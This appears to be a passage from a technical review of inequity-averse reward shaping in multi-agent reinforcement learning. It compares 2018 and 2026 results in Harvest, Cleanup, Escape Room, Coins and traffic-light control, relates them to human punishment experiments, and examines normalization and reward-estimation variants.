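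The paper also argues that enforcers will avoid shooting each other for fear of retaliation. This cannot explain the result with one enforcer, which had no other enforcer to avoid. With several enforcers, the threat of retaliation protects any agent that would shoot back, even if that agent is a heavy eater.

An agent stripping a patch is usually earning faster than the others, so an enforcer closes the largest gap by hitting it. But the enforcer reacts to that agent's lead, not to the damage to the orchard, so it has little reason to fire if all five agents strip it at the same speed.

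The fine can also fall on an agent that harvests carefully. Suppose one agent strips its corner of the orchard, gains a lead of ten apples, and then finds nothing more to eat. With γλ = 0.96, its smoothed reward falls to 0.17 after 100 steps. A careful agent that has kept its patch alive and eats every five steps has a smoothed reward of about 5. If the other three agents have the same smoothed reward as the first, the first agent now gains by fining the careful one.

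### Punishment among people

Economists see similar behaviour in people and call it antisocial punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player had 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. In one version, players could then spend one token to remove three from another member of the group.

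Contributions in three of the cities show how much the effect of punishment varied:

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 groups of participants, the option to punish raised contributions in 11 and made no significant difference in five. All groups punished free-riders to a broadly similar degree, but they differed in how much they punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, participants punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The more a group punished high contributors, the less it cooperated. Revenge seems to be part of the explanation, since players who were punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next.

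That correlation does not show which came first. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied the amount of cooperation directly and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high. Low cooperation in cities like Athens may therefore be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause.

*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* points out that human punishment also lowers a group's efficiency in the short term, and that a group needs many interactions to make up the loss. The fining beam is far more extreme, taking 50 for every 1 its user gives up, compared with 3 in the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues.

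The effect of punishment on cooperation among people also depends on the kind of dilemma. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally common. Antisocial punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game. In a second version, where the lowest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, the option to punish raised contributions substantially, even though participants used it less. Success in Harvest is therefore weak evidence of success in other games, and Cleanup is already a counterexample.

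### Prosocial or spiteful?

In an ordinary public goods game, it is hard to tell whether people punish because they dislike being behind, since a free-rider both behaves badly and earns more. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, separated the two by including a condition in which punishment could not change the pay-off difference between punisher and target. In that condition, defectors stopped punishing cooperators, which they had been doing out of spite, but cooperators kept punishing defectors and even spent more on it.

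An agent with a penalty for being behind would act like those defectors. If a hit took 50 from the agent that fired as well as from its target, the agent in the first example would still be ten behind its rival and would also fall 50 behind each bystander, so it would never fire. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation for unfair acts is the most important motive for punishment among people who care about fairness, but the Fehr-Schmidt formula has no term for retaliation.

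Other experiments disagree about whether inequality motivates punishment. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) found that people punished cheats only when the cheating left them with less than the cheat. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) found that people did not reliably punish inequality that arose without making anyone worse off. A simulation study, *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009), compared artificial populations with Fehr and Gächter's data and concluded that aversion to being behind describes people well, although one of its populations with that preference punished far more than people do.

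In the most recent test, *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) registered their predictions in advance and had 320 participants play a single round, so nobody could punish in order to improve later rounds. For some groups, a tax redistributed part of the earnings before the punishment stage. Participants with a stronger dislike of inequality did not punish free-riders more, and redistribution did not significantly reduce punishment. In an exploratory analysis, richer players received more punishment when starting endowments were very unequal and no redistribution followed. The measure of inequality aversion did not separate dislike of being behind from dislike of being ahead, so the study does not test α directly. Together, the studies suggest that being behind accounts for some human punishment, probably the smaller part.

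For artificial agents, the motive is known because the designer wrote it into the reward. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. They distinguish this from punishing someone for another purpose, such as deterring a later offence. They worry that spiteful agents will be more willing to enter damaging conflicts, because such agents count the other side's losses as a benefit.

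An agent with α = 5 meets this definition whenever it is behind. In Take apples, such agents destroyed a richer neighbour's food and got nothing for it. Their spite is limited because they gain nothing by harming an agent that has no more than they do, and they can also close a gap by earning more themselves. But "prosocial" doesn't describe them, because their reward includes neither the state of the orchard nor the group's total. They help the group when the agent that is ahead is also doing the damage.

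Macé and colleagues note that designers want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and need good tests to tell this from spite. A simple test in Harvest is whether an agent fires in the last step of an episode, when an agent that fined others only to protect the future harvest would have no reason to. The agent in the first example would still gain 7.75 by firing then, even if the orchard were already bare.

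## Results with other algorithms, games and group sizes

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties with one learning algorithm in their own versions of two games. Mohamed and colleagues came closest to an independent replication by giving the same kind of reward to agents trained with PPO. Groups of three and five agents again did much better at keeping the river clean with a penalty for being ahead, but groups of seven did not. In the orchard, inequity-averse agents did worse than agents with no social term.

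### The 2026 experiments

Mohamed and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that cannot see each other's rewards. For comparison, they also trained agents that can, using smoothed rewards and both penalties as in the 2018 paper. Each agent learns independently using PPO, an algorithm that makes several passes over each batch of experience and limits how much those passes can change the policy.

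| Game | Agents in the main runs | Training steps | What cooperation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 5 | 500,000 | pulling a lever that only benefits others |
| Clean Up | 5 | 5 million | cleaning the river |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 5 million | leaving apples to regrow |

In the main runs, agents see the whole map. Apples give the same reward as in 2018, and fines in Commons Harvest are the same size.

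For each game and type of agent, the team tried a range of weights on three seeds (a seed fixes the random numbers used in a run). They scored each setting by its average result minus one standard deviation, which favours consistent settings over those with one lucky run. They selected settings once by collective return and once by Nash welfare, then trained each selected setting from scratch on eight new seeds and reported only those results. The ± figures below are 95% confidence intervals across the eight seeds.

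### Escape Room

In Escape Room, where plain PPO agents never learn to pull the lever, inequity-averse agents reached the maximum of 17 points per episode on all eight seeds. Their selected weights were α = 0 and β = 1, so agents were penalized only for getting more reward than others.

Suppose three of the five agents pull the lever while two wait at the door. If one of the three stops, the door stays shut and the two remaining pullers lose 1 at every step, so the agent that stopped gets further ahead of them. With β = 1 and an illustrative γλ of 0.96, its penalties for being ahead total about 7 over the five steps of an episode. If it pulls, it loses only 1, because the episode ends when the door opens, so it does better by pulling.

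A large α would undo this. Each puller ends up 11 points behind two other agents, which adds a penalty of 5.5α. Under the same assumptions, stopping becomes the better choice once α exceeds about 1.1.

The β of 1 is much larger than the 0.05 used in 2018, but an episode here lasts at most five steps, so the penalty for any one lead cannot last long.

The outcome is efficient but very unequal. In every episode, the same two agents gain 10 and the same three lose 1. With α = 0, the pullers incur no penalty for receiving less reward than the others. The smoothed rewards also reset to zero after each episode, so the reward doesn't depend on who pulled in the previous episode.

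Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a running record of returns over roughly the last 100 episodes and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. All eight groups then shared the lever, and the worst-off agent gained 0.94 per episode instead of losing 1. The collective return fell to about 12.5. The runs with and without the record also used different PPO settings. In similar groups whose agents estimated each other's rewards, each agent chose independently whether to pull the lever, so too many or too few often pulled it.

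### Clean Up

On all three tuning seeds, a strong penalty for being ahead stopped agents in Clean Up from collecting apples, so the search selected a weak penalty. With it, groups of five collected 964 apples per episode, almost four times as many as plain PPO agents.

| Agents | Collective return, plain PPO | Collective return, inequity-averse | Poorest agent, plain PPO | Poorest agent, inequity-averse |
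|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 48 | 216 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 5 | 96 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 5 | 11 |

This supports the 2018 result for Cleanup more than the word "weak" might suggest. In the groups of three and seven, the selected weights were α = 0 and β = 0.03. Hughes and colleagues also found that only the penalty for being ahead (β) helped in this game, with their strongest results at β = 0.05. The two β values are only roughly comparable because the effect of β depends on how quickly the smoothed rewards fade.

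The division of labour also resembles the 2018 result, in which two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. In the new groups of five, the two poorest agents did at least 71% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. Even the poorest agent collected 96 apples, about half the group's average of 193, so it must have spent part of its time in the field.

In another set of runs, agents saw only a 15×15 window, as in the 2018 experiments. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights again, this time on two seeds, and trained for 7 million steps. The inequity-averse agents collected 573 apples. When the comparison also included an estimate of each agent's future rewards, they collected none. The critic computes that estimate from the other agent's window, which may show a part of the map whose value the critic has not learned to estimate from that position.

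### Larger groups

In Clean Up, five agents collect more apples in total than three, but the number of apples per agent falls from 273 with three agents to 193 with five and 49 with seven. With seven agents, the results vary so much between seeds that the penalty has no clear benefit over plain PPO. In Escape Room, the return with ten agents was 3.8 out of a possible 45.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group can be behind more agents, and that true rewards exaggerate each comparison, but they say they have not isolated this mechanism. It cannot be the direct cause in Clean Up, because the selected α was 0, so agents were not penalized for being behind. The formula also divides by the number of other agents, so a larger group does not by itself increase a penalty.

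A different explanation fits the formula better. If the river needs about two cleaners whatever the group size, an eater is ahead of two of the four others in a group of five, but two of the six others in a group of seven. The same β then gives a penalty one third smaller in the larger group, so eaters have less reason to take a turn cleaning the river.

The choice of weights may also matter. In the seven-agent game, agents that used the same formula with estimates of the others' rewards collected 1,069 apples, with α = 0.003 and β = 0.1. In the five-agent version, such estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. If they were about as accurate with seven agents, the two types of agent received nearly the same signal and differed mainly in β, which was more than three times as large for one type as for the other. Three tuning seeds may have been too few to find the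 right weight for the agents that saw true rewards.

### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, the inequity-averse groups had an average collective return of −1,935. Eating apples can only raise the return, so the negative total must come from fines. Plain PPO agents had a collective return of 211 ± 2. They depleted the orchard quickly, eating their apples at step 46 on average, but even their lowest-scoring agent got 28.

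The average of −1,935 is misleading, however, because one of the eight groups probably produced almost all of the loss. That group probably finished near −15,500, which corresponds to about 300 hits in a 1,000-step episode, while the other seven earned almost nothing. The confidence interval is ±4,576, or 2.36 times the average. If no group ends above zero, eight runs can produce a ratio that high only if one run accounts for the whole loss and the other seven end at zero. The Nash welfare of 0.2 ± 0.1 supports this reading, because it means hardly any agent ended with apples. The setting selected by Nash welfare shows the same pattern, with a return of −1,678 ± 3,990.

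Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and these figures suggest that the first outcome was much more common. The inequity penalties easily explain it. If no agent eats, their rewards are equal and neither penalty applies. An agent that starts to eat is penalised for being ahead and gives the others a reason to fire at it, which cuts its reward by 50. A group can therefore settle into eating nothing and leaving the orchard full.

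An agent with α and β both close to zero is almost a plain PPO agent, so some pair of small weights should have earned about 211. Either the tuning search did not include weights that small, or the selected setting did far better on the three tuning seeds than on the eight test seeds. The experiment shows that the selected weights fail, but not whether smaller ones would help.

With nine agents, the return fell to −12,818. But returns collapsed at that group size for nearly every type of agent with a social term, including agents rewarded for the others' success, so inequity aversion is not the only possible cause.

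### What could explain the difference from 2018

The two studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Hughes and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A3C | PPO |
| Agents in Harvest | 5 | 7 |
| Inequity-averse agents in Harvest | 1 is enough | all 7 |
| View | 15×15 window | whole map in the main runs |
| Agents see everyone's smoothed reward | yes | no |
| Choice of weights | best results of a sweep | three tuning seeds, eight test seeds |

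The algorithm alone is an unlikely explanation, since PPO agents with a penalty for being ahead did well in Clean Up. The algorithm could still matter for policing, which requires agents to discover that an action that immediately lowers their reward by 1 can increase their total reward over time.

The number of enforcers is a more likely explanation. In 2018, a single agent averse to being behind could keep four others in check, whereas all seven agents in the new study had the same social term. One fine can then set off more, so a group of seven could easily end up with hundreds. But Hughes and colleagues reported that even a single enforcer worked, which implies that larger numbers did too. The number of enforcers therefore cannot be the full explanation unless seven agents are much harder to stabilize than five.

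The agents' observations may be just as important. In the 2018 study, each agent observed the smoothed rewards of all agents. In the new study, agents observe only the map, and in the main runs they have no memory of earlier steps. The critic therefore lacks information about which agents are earning more, which makes its predictions less accurate and the advantages noisier. An enforcer has trouble choosing a target for the same reason.

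Training length is harder to judge. Five million steps amount to 5,000 episodes. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) trained PPO agents for longer in versions of the same games, using 10 million steps for Harvest and 20 million for Cleanup. Groups in Perolat and colleagues' earlier commons game also went through a long period of depletion before recovering. But when Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training in one version of Commons Harvest to 14 million steps, the agents that estimated each other's rewards barely improved. They do not report the same test for inequity-averse agents with true rewards.

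Tuning could make the older results look better than they were, because a search that keeps the strongest results tends to favour lucky runs. Fresh seeds expose failures that the search missed. For instance, if a setting leads agents to fine each other repeatedly in one group out of eight, three tuning seeds will miss it about two times in three.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The most useful next step would be a small experiment that puts a single enforcer among plain PPO agents in Commons Harvest, first without and then with access to the smoothed rewards. If the orchard survived, the 2018 finding about policing would hold with a modern algorithm, and the collapse would be due to giving every agent the same penalty.

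### Baselines that leave out the smoothing

Inequity aversion has also done badly as a baseline for evaluating new methods. Kim and Sycara (2025) made this comparison with independent PPO learners and four seeds in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*.

Their own method changes the learning update and leaves the rewards as they are. Each agent computes two gradients, the directions in which to adjust its policy to raise its own return ($g_{\text{ind}}$) and the group's average return ($g_{\text{col}}$). If the two point in broadly the same direction, the agent follows a weighted mix of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. For example, an agent that earns less than the group average follows $g_{\text{ind}} - (g_{\text{ind}}\cdot u)\,u$, where $u$ is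 the unit vector in the direction of $g_{\text{col}}$.

Kim and Sycara prove that such an update lowers neither return when the objectives are smooth and the steps are small enough. They also prove that the two returns converge if conflicts keep recurring.

The methods were tested in Cleanup, Harvest and an unequal version of Coins. Cleanup and Harvest were played with four agents, of which two always started near the apples and the other two farther away. In Coins, two agents each have a colour and get 1 for picking up any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. In the unequal version, 15 of the 16 coins are green, so the green agent has a large advantage.

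In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively, like agents trained on their own rewards alone. In Harvest they learned only a little. Their rewards were nevertheless quite evenly divided in two of the games. Subtracting the paper's Gini coefficients from 1 gives the equality index:

| Agents trained with | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| own reward only | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
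| inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| gradient adjustment | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The formula that Kim and Sycara print for the inequity-averse agents compares the rewards of a single step, with no smoothing. This changes the method completely. When agents rarely eat in the same step, the formula reduces to

$$\hat r_i = (1-\beta)\,r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

Nothing in this reward encourages cleaning. With α = 0, the agent is selfish and its rewards are slightly smaller. With a positive α, it has a reason not to clean, because a clean river gives the others more apples, and each of those apples lowers its own reward.

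In Coins, the single-step comparison makes more sense, because the harm comes at the same time as the gain. Taking the other agent's coin opens a gap of 3, so the taker's reward is 1 − 3β, which is negative for any β above one third. The formula can therefore discourage stealing, which may be why inequity aversion made the outcome much more equal. Kim and Sycara do not report their α or β, so readers cannot check whether their β was above one third.

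If the code follows the printed formula, the failure in Cleanup is expected and provides very little evidence about the 2018 method. The same caution applies to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which uses A2C, a close relative of A3C, and describes its inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards at the previous time step. Demir and colleagues, however, kept the smoothing.

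### Traffic lights

The method has had some success outside grid games. Hassanjani, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem*, applied it to simulated traffic, with each agent controlling the lights at one intersection. An agent's extrinsic reward is higher when the queues at its intersection are shorter. The agents share information with their neighbours through an existing system called CoLight. Their learning algorithm is quite different from A3C and PPO. It is a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value.

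The simulation used traffic data from 16 intersections in Hangzhou, China. Hassanjani and colleagues kept the smoothed rewards and tried every pair of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, where a negative weight turns a penalty into a bonus. They ran each of the 121 pairs three times.

| Type of weights | Best pair | Average travel time (seconds) | Pairs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| no social term (CoLight) | α = 0, β = 0 | 349.1 | 1 |
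| penalty for being behind only | α = 0.4, β = 0 | 344.6 | 5 |
| penalty for being ahead only | α = 0, β = 0.4 | 320.7 | 5 |
| both penalties | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | 325.1 | 25 |
| any | α = 0.6, β = −0.2 | 309.1 | 121 |

A penalty for being ahead cut travel time by 8%, while a penalty for being behind made little difference. The best pair of weights cut it by 11%, but it rewards agents for being ahead, a preference that Fehr and Schmidt excluded from their model. An agent with these weights gains extra reward from shortening its own queue whether it is ahead or behind, so the social term strengthens its ordinary incentive. This may help at an intersection, where clearing one's own queue is often useful to everyone, but it would be a poor choice in an orchard, where agents need to limit their own harvesting.

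The 11% is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of 121 averages, each from only three runs, and Hassanjani and colleagues report the same runs that they used to choose the weights. A search that covers more pairs of weights is more likely to get its best result by luck, so the difference between 309 and 321 seconds is weak evidence that rewarding a lead works better than penalizing it.

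On a second data set, from 12 intersections in Jinan, the best combination of weights cut travel time by 7% compared with CoLight, which has no social term, and by 9.2% compared with agents that had only the usual penalty for being ahead. These figures imply that the penalty alone made journeys about 2% longer than with CoLight.

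## Unequal agents and unseen rewards

An intersection on a main road has longer queues than one on a side street, however well its controller times the lights. A difference between the two controllers' rewards is therefore poor evidence of which does more for the network. Inequity penalties rely on this comparison, treating an agent that earns more as having taken more than its share, which makes sense only if all agents have the same opportunities. Computing the penalties also requires every agent's rewards, which are usually private outside a simulation.

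### A prisoner with five extra years

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal agents with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the pay-offs are years in prison. The column player has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Row defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But if the column player defects while the row player cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three. In a raw comparison, the defector is two years behind the player it exploited, so the defector incurs the penalty for being behind and the cooperator incurs the penalty for being ahead.

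With these pay-offs, the Fehr-Schmidt formula distorts the incentives. The column player is behind in every cell, and defecting always narrows the gap by 3, so defecting is worth 1 + 3α to it instead of 1. For the row player, defecting always widens its lead by 3, so with β above 1/3 it cooperates whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is then for the row player to cooperate and the column player to defect. If neither prisoner had a record, a β of 1/3 would be enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

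The remedy is to place each player's pay-off on a scale that runs from its own worst outcome (0) to its own best (1):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Neither player is ahead when both act alike. When one exploits the other, the defector is ahead by 1, whichever player it is, and so can again be identified by comparison.

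Normalizing the comparison also weakens the social term if the designer keeps the old weights. The method rescales only the rewards used in the comparison and leaves the agent's own reward in years. A defector still saves one year, but its lead over a cooperator is now 1 instead of the 3 it would be between equal prisoners, so β has to be at least 1 to deter it.

In the human experiments that Demir and colleagues review, unequal pay-offs generally reduced cooperation. Several studies found that disadvantaged players defected more often, but another found that players with high rewards were particularly unlikely to cooperate.

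### Measuring each agent against its own record

In a game over many steps, nobody knows the best and worst outcomes beforehand. Demir and colleagues therefore use the lowest and highest smoothed rewards that an agent has had so far. With $m_i$ for the lowest and $M_i$ for the highest, the agent's normalized value is

$$n_i^t = \frac{e_i^t - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

This normalized smoothed reward replaces $e_i^t$ in both penalties. It always lies between 0 and 1.

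Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1.5 for every apple and another gets 0.5, and each eats an apple every five steps. With γλ = 0.891, as in these experiments, their smoothed rewards average about 2.75 and 0.92. The first agent appears much better off, although the two behave identically. If each agent's smoothed reward has ranged from zero to twice its current value, both normalized values are 0.5 and the gap disappears. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to its smoothed reward, never changes its normalized value.

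The second modification gives each agent $i$ its own multiplier $\phi_i$ for the social term, so that its weights become $\phi_i\alpha$ and $\phi_i\beta$. Demir and colleagues compare this to taxation, where people with more income or influence contribute more. An agent whose actions have larger effects should have a stronger social motive. The designer sets the multipliers by hand:

| Game variant | Agent type | φ | α after weighting | β after weighting |
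|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | low-reward | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| | high-reward | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Coins, biased spawning | standard | 13.5 | 0.675 | 1.35 |
| | spawn-biased | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | low-reward | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| | high-reward | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | standard | 4 | 12 | 0.2 |
| | wide-beam | 6 | 18 | 0.3 |

Every multiplier is at least 4, so the multipliers make up for the smaller gaps that normalization produces as well as distinguishing between agents. In the variant with biased spawning, the agent with the special power has the smaller multiplier, which doesn't fit the stated principle. The multiplier raises both weights together, so in Harvest the agents with the wider beam also have the strongest aversion to being behind, which gives them the strongest reason to fire at anyone doing better than they are.

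### Learning about others from neighbours

The third modification restricts each agent to information it can get locally, whereas Hughes and colleagues showed every agent all the smoothed rewards. Each agent keeps a record of every other agent's normalized smoothed reward and when it was last updated. At each step, it reads the current values of the agents in its view. For an agent out of view, it copies the most recent record held by any agent it can see.

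For example, A can see B but not C, and B saw C four steps ago. A then uses B's four-step-old figure for C until it meets C itself or someone with fresher news. (In the published algorithm, A compares only the records of agents in view. It could therefore replace its own record of C with an older one. Including A's own record in the comparison would fix this.)

In the Harvest experiments, the average age of these records soon fell to a low level. Coins doesn't test this part of the method, because each agent sees the whole grid. Local feedback also leaves most of the privacy problem unsolved. An agent no longer needs access to everyone's earnings at once, but it still reads the earnings of nearby agents and relies on them to report the others' earnings honestly.

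### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues trained independent deep Q-networks and ran each experiment ten times. In their version of Coins, episodes last 500 steps and the grid holds at most one coin at a time. Harvest has ten agents, five of each type, and its episodes last 1,000 steps. Each agent sees an 11×11 window, and a hit with the beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it.

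Two of the four variants change the rewards. Low-reward agents get 0.5 per apple or coin and high-reward agents get 1.5. In Coins, the low-reward agent loses 1 when the other agent takes its coin, and the high-reward agent loses 3. The other two variants change the effects of actions. In Harvest, half of the agents have a wider beam. In Coins, when the spawn-biased agent takes the other agent's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

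| Variant | No social term | Raw comparison | With all three modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | both take any coin, average return near 0 | some cooperation, less from the high-reward agent | both take only their own coins |
| Coins, biased spawning | both take any coin, spawn-biased agent earns less | more cooperation | full cooperation, reached much faster |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | orchard depleted, low-reward agents fire more | low-reward agents stop moving | both types harvest, with less firing |
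| Harvest, unequal beams | frequent firing, most effective from wide beams | higher returns, but a wider gap between types | gap between types closes, with less firing |

The zero return in Coins follows from the pay-offs. Suppose one coin of each colour appears and each agent is equally likely to get either. The high-reward agent expects 1.5 from the one coin it collects on average, but half the time it loses 3 because the other agent takes the coin of its colour. The low-reward agent expects 0.5 and loses 1 half the time, so both agents have an expected return of zero.

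It is less clear why the high-reward agent has more trouble cooperating under a raw comparison. The penalties may encourage it to retaliate. A theft lowers its reward by 3 and raises the thief's by 0.5, which puts it 3.5 behind, and taking a coin in return narrows that gap.

The most striking result is in Harvest with unequal rewards, where the low-reward agents became inactive. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalties these agents incur for being behind. With α = 3 and every agent eating an apple every five steps, a low-reward agent is about 1.83 behind five of its nine companions. It loses about 3 per step in penalties and earns 0.1 per step from apples. But the penalty also makes eating more valuable. One more apple narrows five gaps, which saves about 7 in discounted penalties on top of the 0.5 from the apple itself, so by this calculation the low-reward agents should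 have eaten as fast as they could.

The real obstacle may be learning. A loss of 3 per step, discounted at 0.99, adds up to about −300, and the low-reward agent's Q-network must detect a difference of 7 or 8 between action values of that size. Most of the −300 depends on what the other agents do, so it also fluctuates a great deal. A normalized gap can't exceed 1, so the penalties stay bounded.

The same experiments included social value orientation, which penalizes an agent for straying from a target ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others. With equality as the target and raw comparisons, low-reward agents singled out high-reward agents to fire at. This makes sense because an agent that earns nothing for 25 steps loses 94% of its smoothed reward. With the three modifications, low-reward agents stopped targeting high-reward ones in particular.

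Demir and colleagues tested the three modifications together, and the multipliers gave the modified version extra settings to tune, so these results don't show that normalization caused the improvement. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types had about the same range of smoothed rewards, so normalization had no difference in scale to correct. The improvement there must come from the larger and unequal weights, the limit on the penalties or the local records. The raw penalties also worked with the same weights in the ordinary versions of both games, so they aren't weak in general.

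### When a normalized comparison misleads

The test games suit the method unusually well because, in the two variants with unequal rewards, the high-reward agent's gains and losses are three times the low-reward agent's, which is the kind of difference that normalization removes. In other settings, the reward range can be misleading.

An agent's range covers only the rewards it has received so far. Suppose a newcomer with normal abilities has been kept away from the apples, so its smoothed reward has never been above 1. It now eats an apple and reaches 1, its highest so far, so its normalized value is 1. A neighbour whose smoothed reward once reached 8 and is now 5 has a normalized value of 0.63. The newcomer counts as ahead and is penalized for it, while the neighbour, with five times the reward, counts as behind. The formula is undefined for an agent that has never had any reward, because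 its range is zero. Demir and colleagues show that the ranges settle quickly during training, which makes the comparison stable, but a range can settle at the wrong value if one group of agents keeps another away from the food.

Rare large losses, such as the fine of 50 in the 2018 games, cause a different error. After one hit, an agent whose best smoothed reward was 5 has a range from about −50 to 5. When the effect of the fine has faded and the agent's smoothed reward is 0, its normalized value is 50/55, or 0.91. An agent that has never been hit and is steadily collecting apples at half its best rate has a value of 0.5. Because the lowest value never expires, one fine early in training makes the fined agent look well off from then on. The Harvest game with removal instead of fines avoids this problem, but the modified method would need changes before anyone used it with the original beam.

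The normalized comparison also has a problem in principle. Under mutual cooperation, one prisoner serves a year and the other serves six, yet the comparison treats them as equal. This is reasonable if the five extra years are a fair consequence of the earlier crime. If they come from a biased court, the comparison hides an inequality that a fair-minded agent ought to notice. Raising φ for the advantaged player doesn't help, because φ multiplies a gap of zero. The analogy with progressive taxation is therefore limited. Such a tax takes more from people who have more, but a normalized comparison gives a rich agent no reason to give up anything to a poor one that is doing as well as it ever does.

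Many people would correct the comparison in the opposite direction. In the Maastricht survey by de Jong and colleagues, participants offered a poorer person about 65% of the money, more than an equal share. A designer who wants equal outcomes may also prefer to act from outside the group. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) train a principal, an outside party that sets the terms on which agents get paid. The principal learns one simple contract for agents of different types, and they report that it equalizes outcomes in a sequential social dilemma without lowering overall performance. Demir and colleagues instead want each agent to do well by its own standards. The right goal depends on why the agents are unequal, which can't be determined from the rewards.

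### Estimating a neighbour's reward from one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues address the other assumption, that agents can observe each other's rewards. They give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In their method, each agent guesses the others' rewards from its own experience, much as a person who sees somebody eat can guess how good the food tastes to them from having eaten similar food.

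During training, each agent receives its own rewards and everybody's observations and actions. It then works as follows:

1. It trains a small model $f_i$ to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next, by minimizing the squared error.
2. It applies the same model to agent $j$'s observations and action. The result, $\hat r_{ij}$, is the reward it would have expected in $j$'s place.
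3. It adds these estimates up into a smoothed reward for $j$ and puts this into the usual penalties.

This works because every observation is centred on the agent it belongs to. If an apple disappears from the centre of any agent's observation, that agent has received a reward of 1. An agent doesn't need the other agents' data when it acts, because its policy uses only its own observation.

An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops seeing examples of apples, and its model could become less accurate at predicting their reward. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own past steps with a nonzero reward and keeps training the model on them. The social term also stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns. In Clean Up, the model's estimates were very close to the true rewards.

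Commons Harvest is harder, partly because of the fines. With squared errors, a 10% error on a fine of 50 adds 25 times as much to the model's loss as missing an apple altogether, so training concentrates on the beam. Games with random rewards would pose another problem. If an event gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model predicts 0.5. An observer with a smoothed reward of 0.5 would then see no gap, although it is always half a point ahead or behind.

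Mohamed and colleagues argue that their agents use only information they could have obtained by watching. This is reasonable when every agent sees the whole map. When agents see only part of it, however, each still receives the observations of others outside its view, which it could not have obtained by watching. The computation also grows with the square of the group size, because every agent has to evaluate everyone's experience. Five agents require 25 evaluations per step, and twelve require 144.

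### Adding a look-ahead

To correct the smoothed reward's bias against cleaners, Mohamed and colleagues add a prediction of future reward to it, whereas Wang and colleagues had replaced past rewards with predictions. Agent $i$ judges agent $j$ by

$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + w\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j^{t+1}), \qquad w = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

Here $e_{ij}^t$ is the smoothed sum of estimated rewards, and $V_i(o_j^{t+1})$ is the return that $i$'s own critic would predict from $j$'s new position. The factor $w$ puts the two on the same scale. An agent that receives a reward of 0.1 per step indefinitely has a discounted future return of 10 when γ = 0.99, and its smoothed reward is 2.5 when γλ = 0.96. With these values $w$ is 0.25, so the scaled return is also 2.5.

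Suppose an eater has a smoothed reward of 2.5 and a cleaner has 0. The eater has nearly emptied its part of the field, so the critic's estimate of its future return is 6. The cleaner is about to reach fresh apples, so its estimate is 14. With the look-ahead, the eater's total is about 4.0 and the cleaner's is about 3.5. The gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5, so an eater averse to being ahead has much less reason to stop eating.

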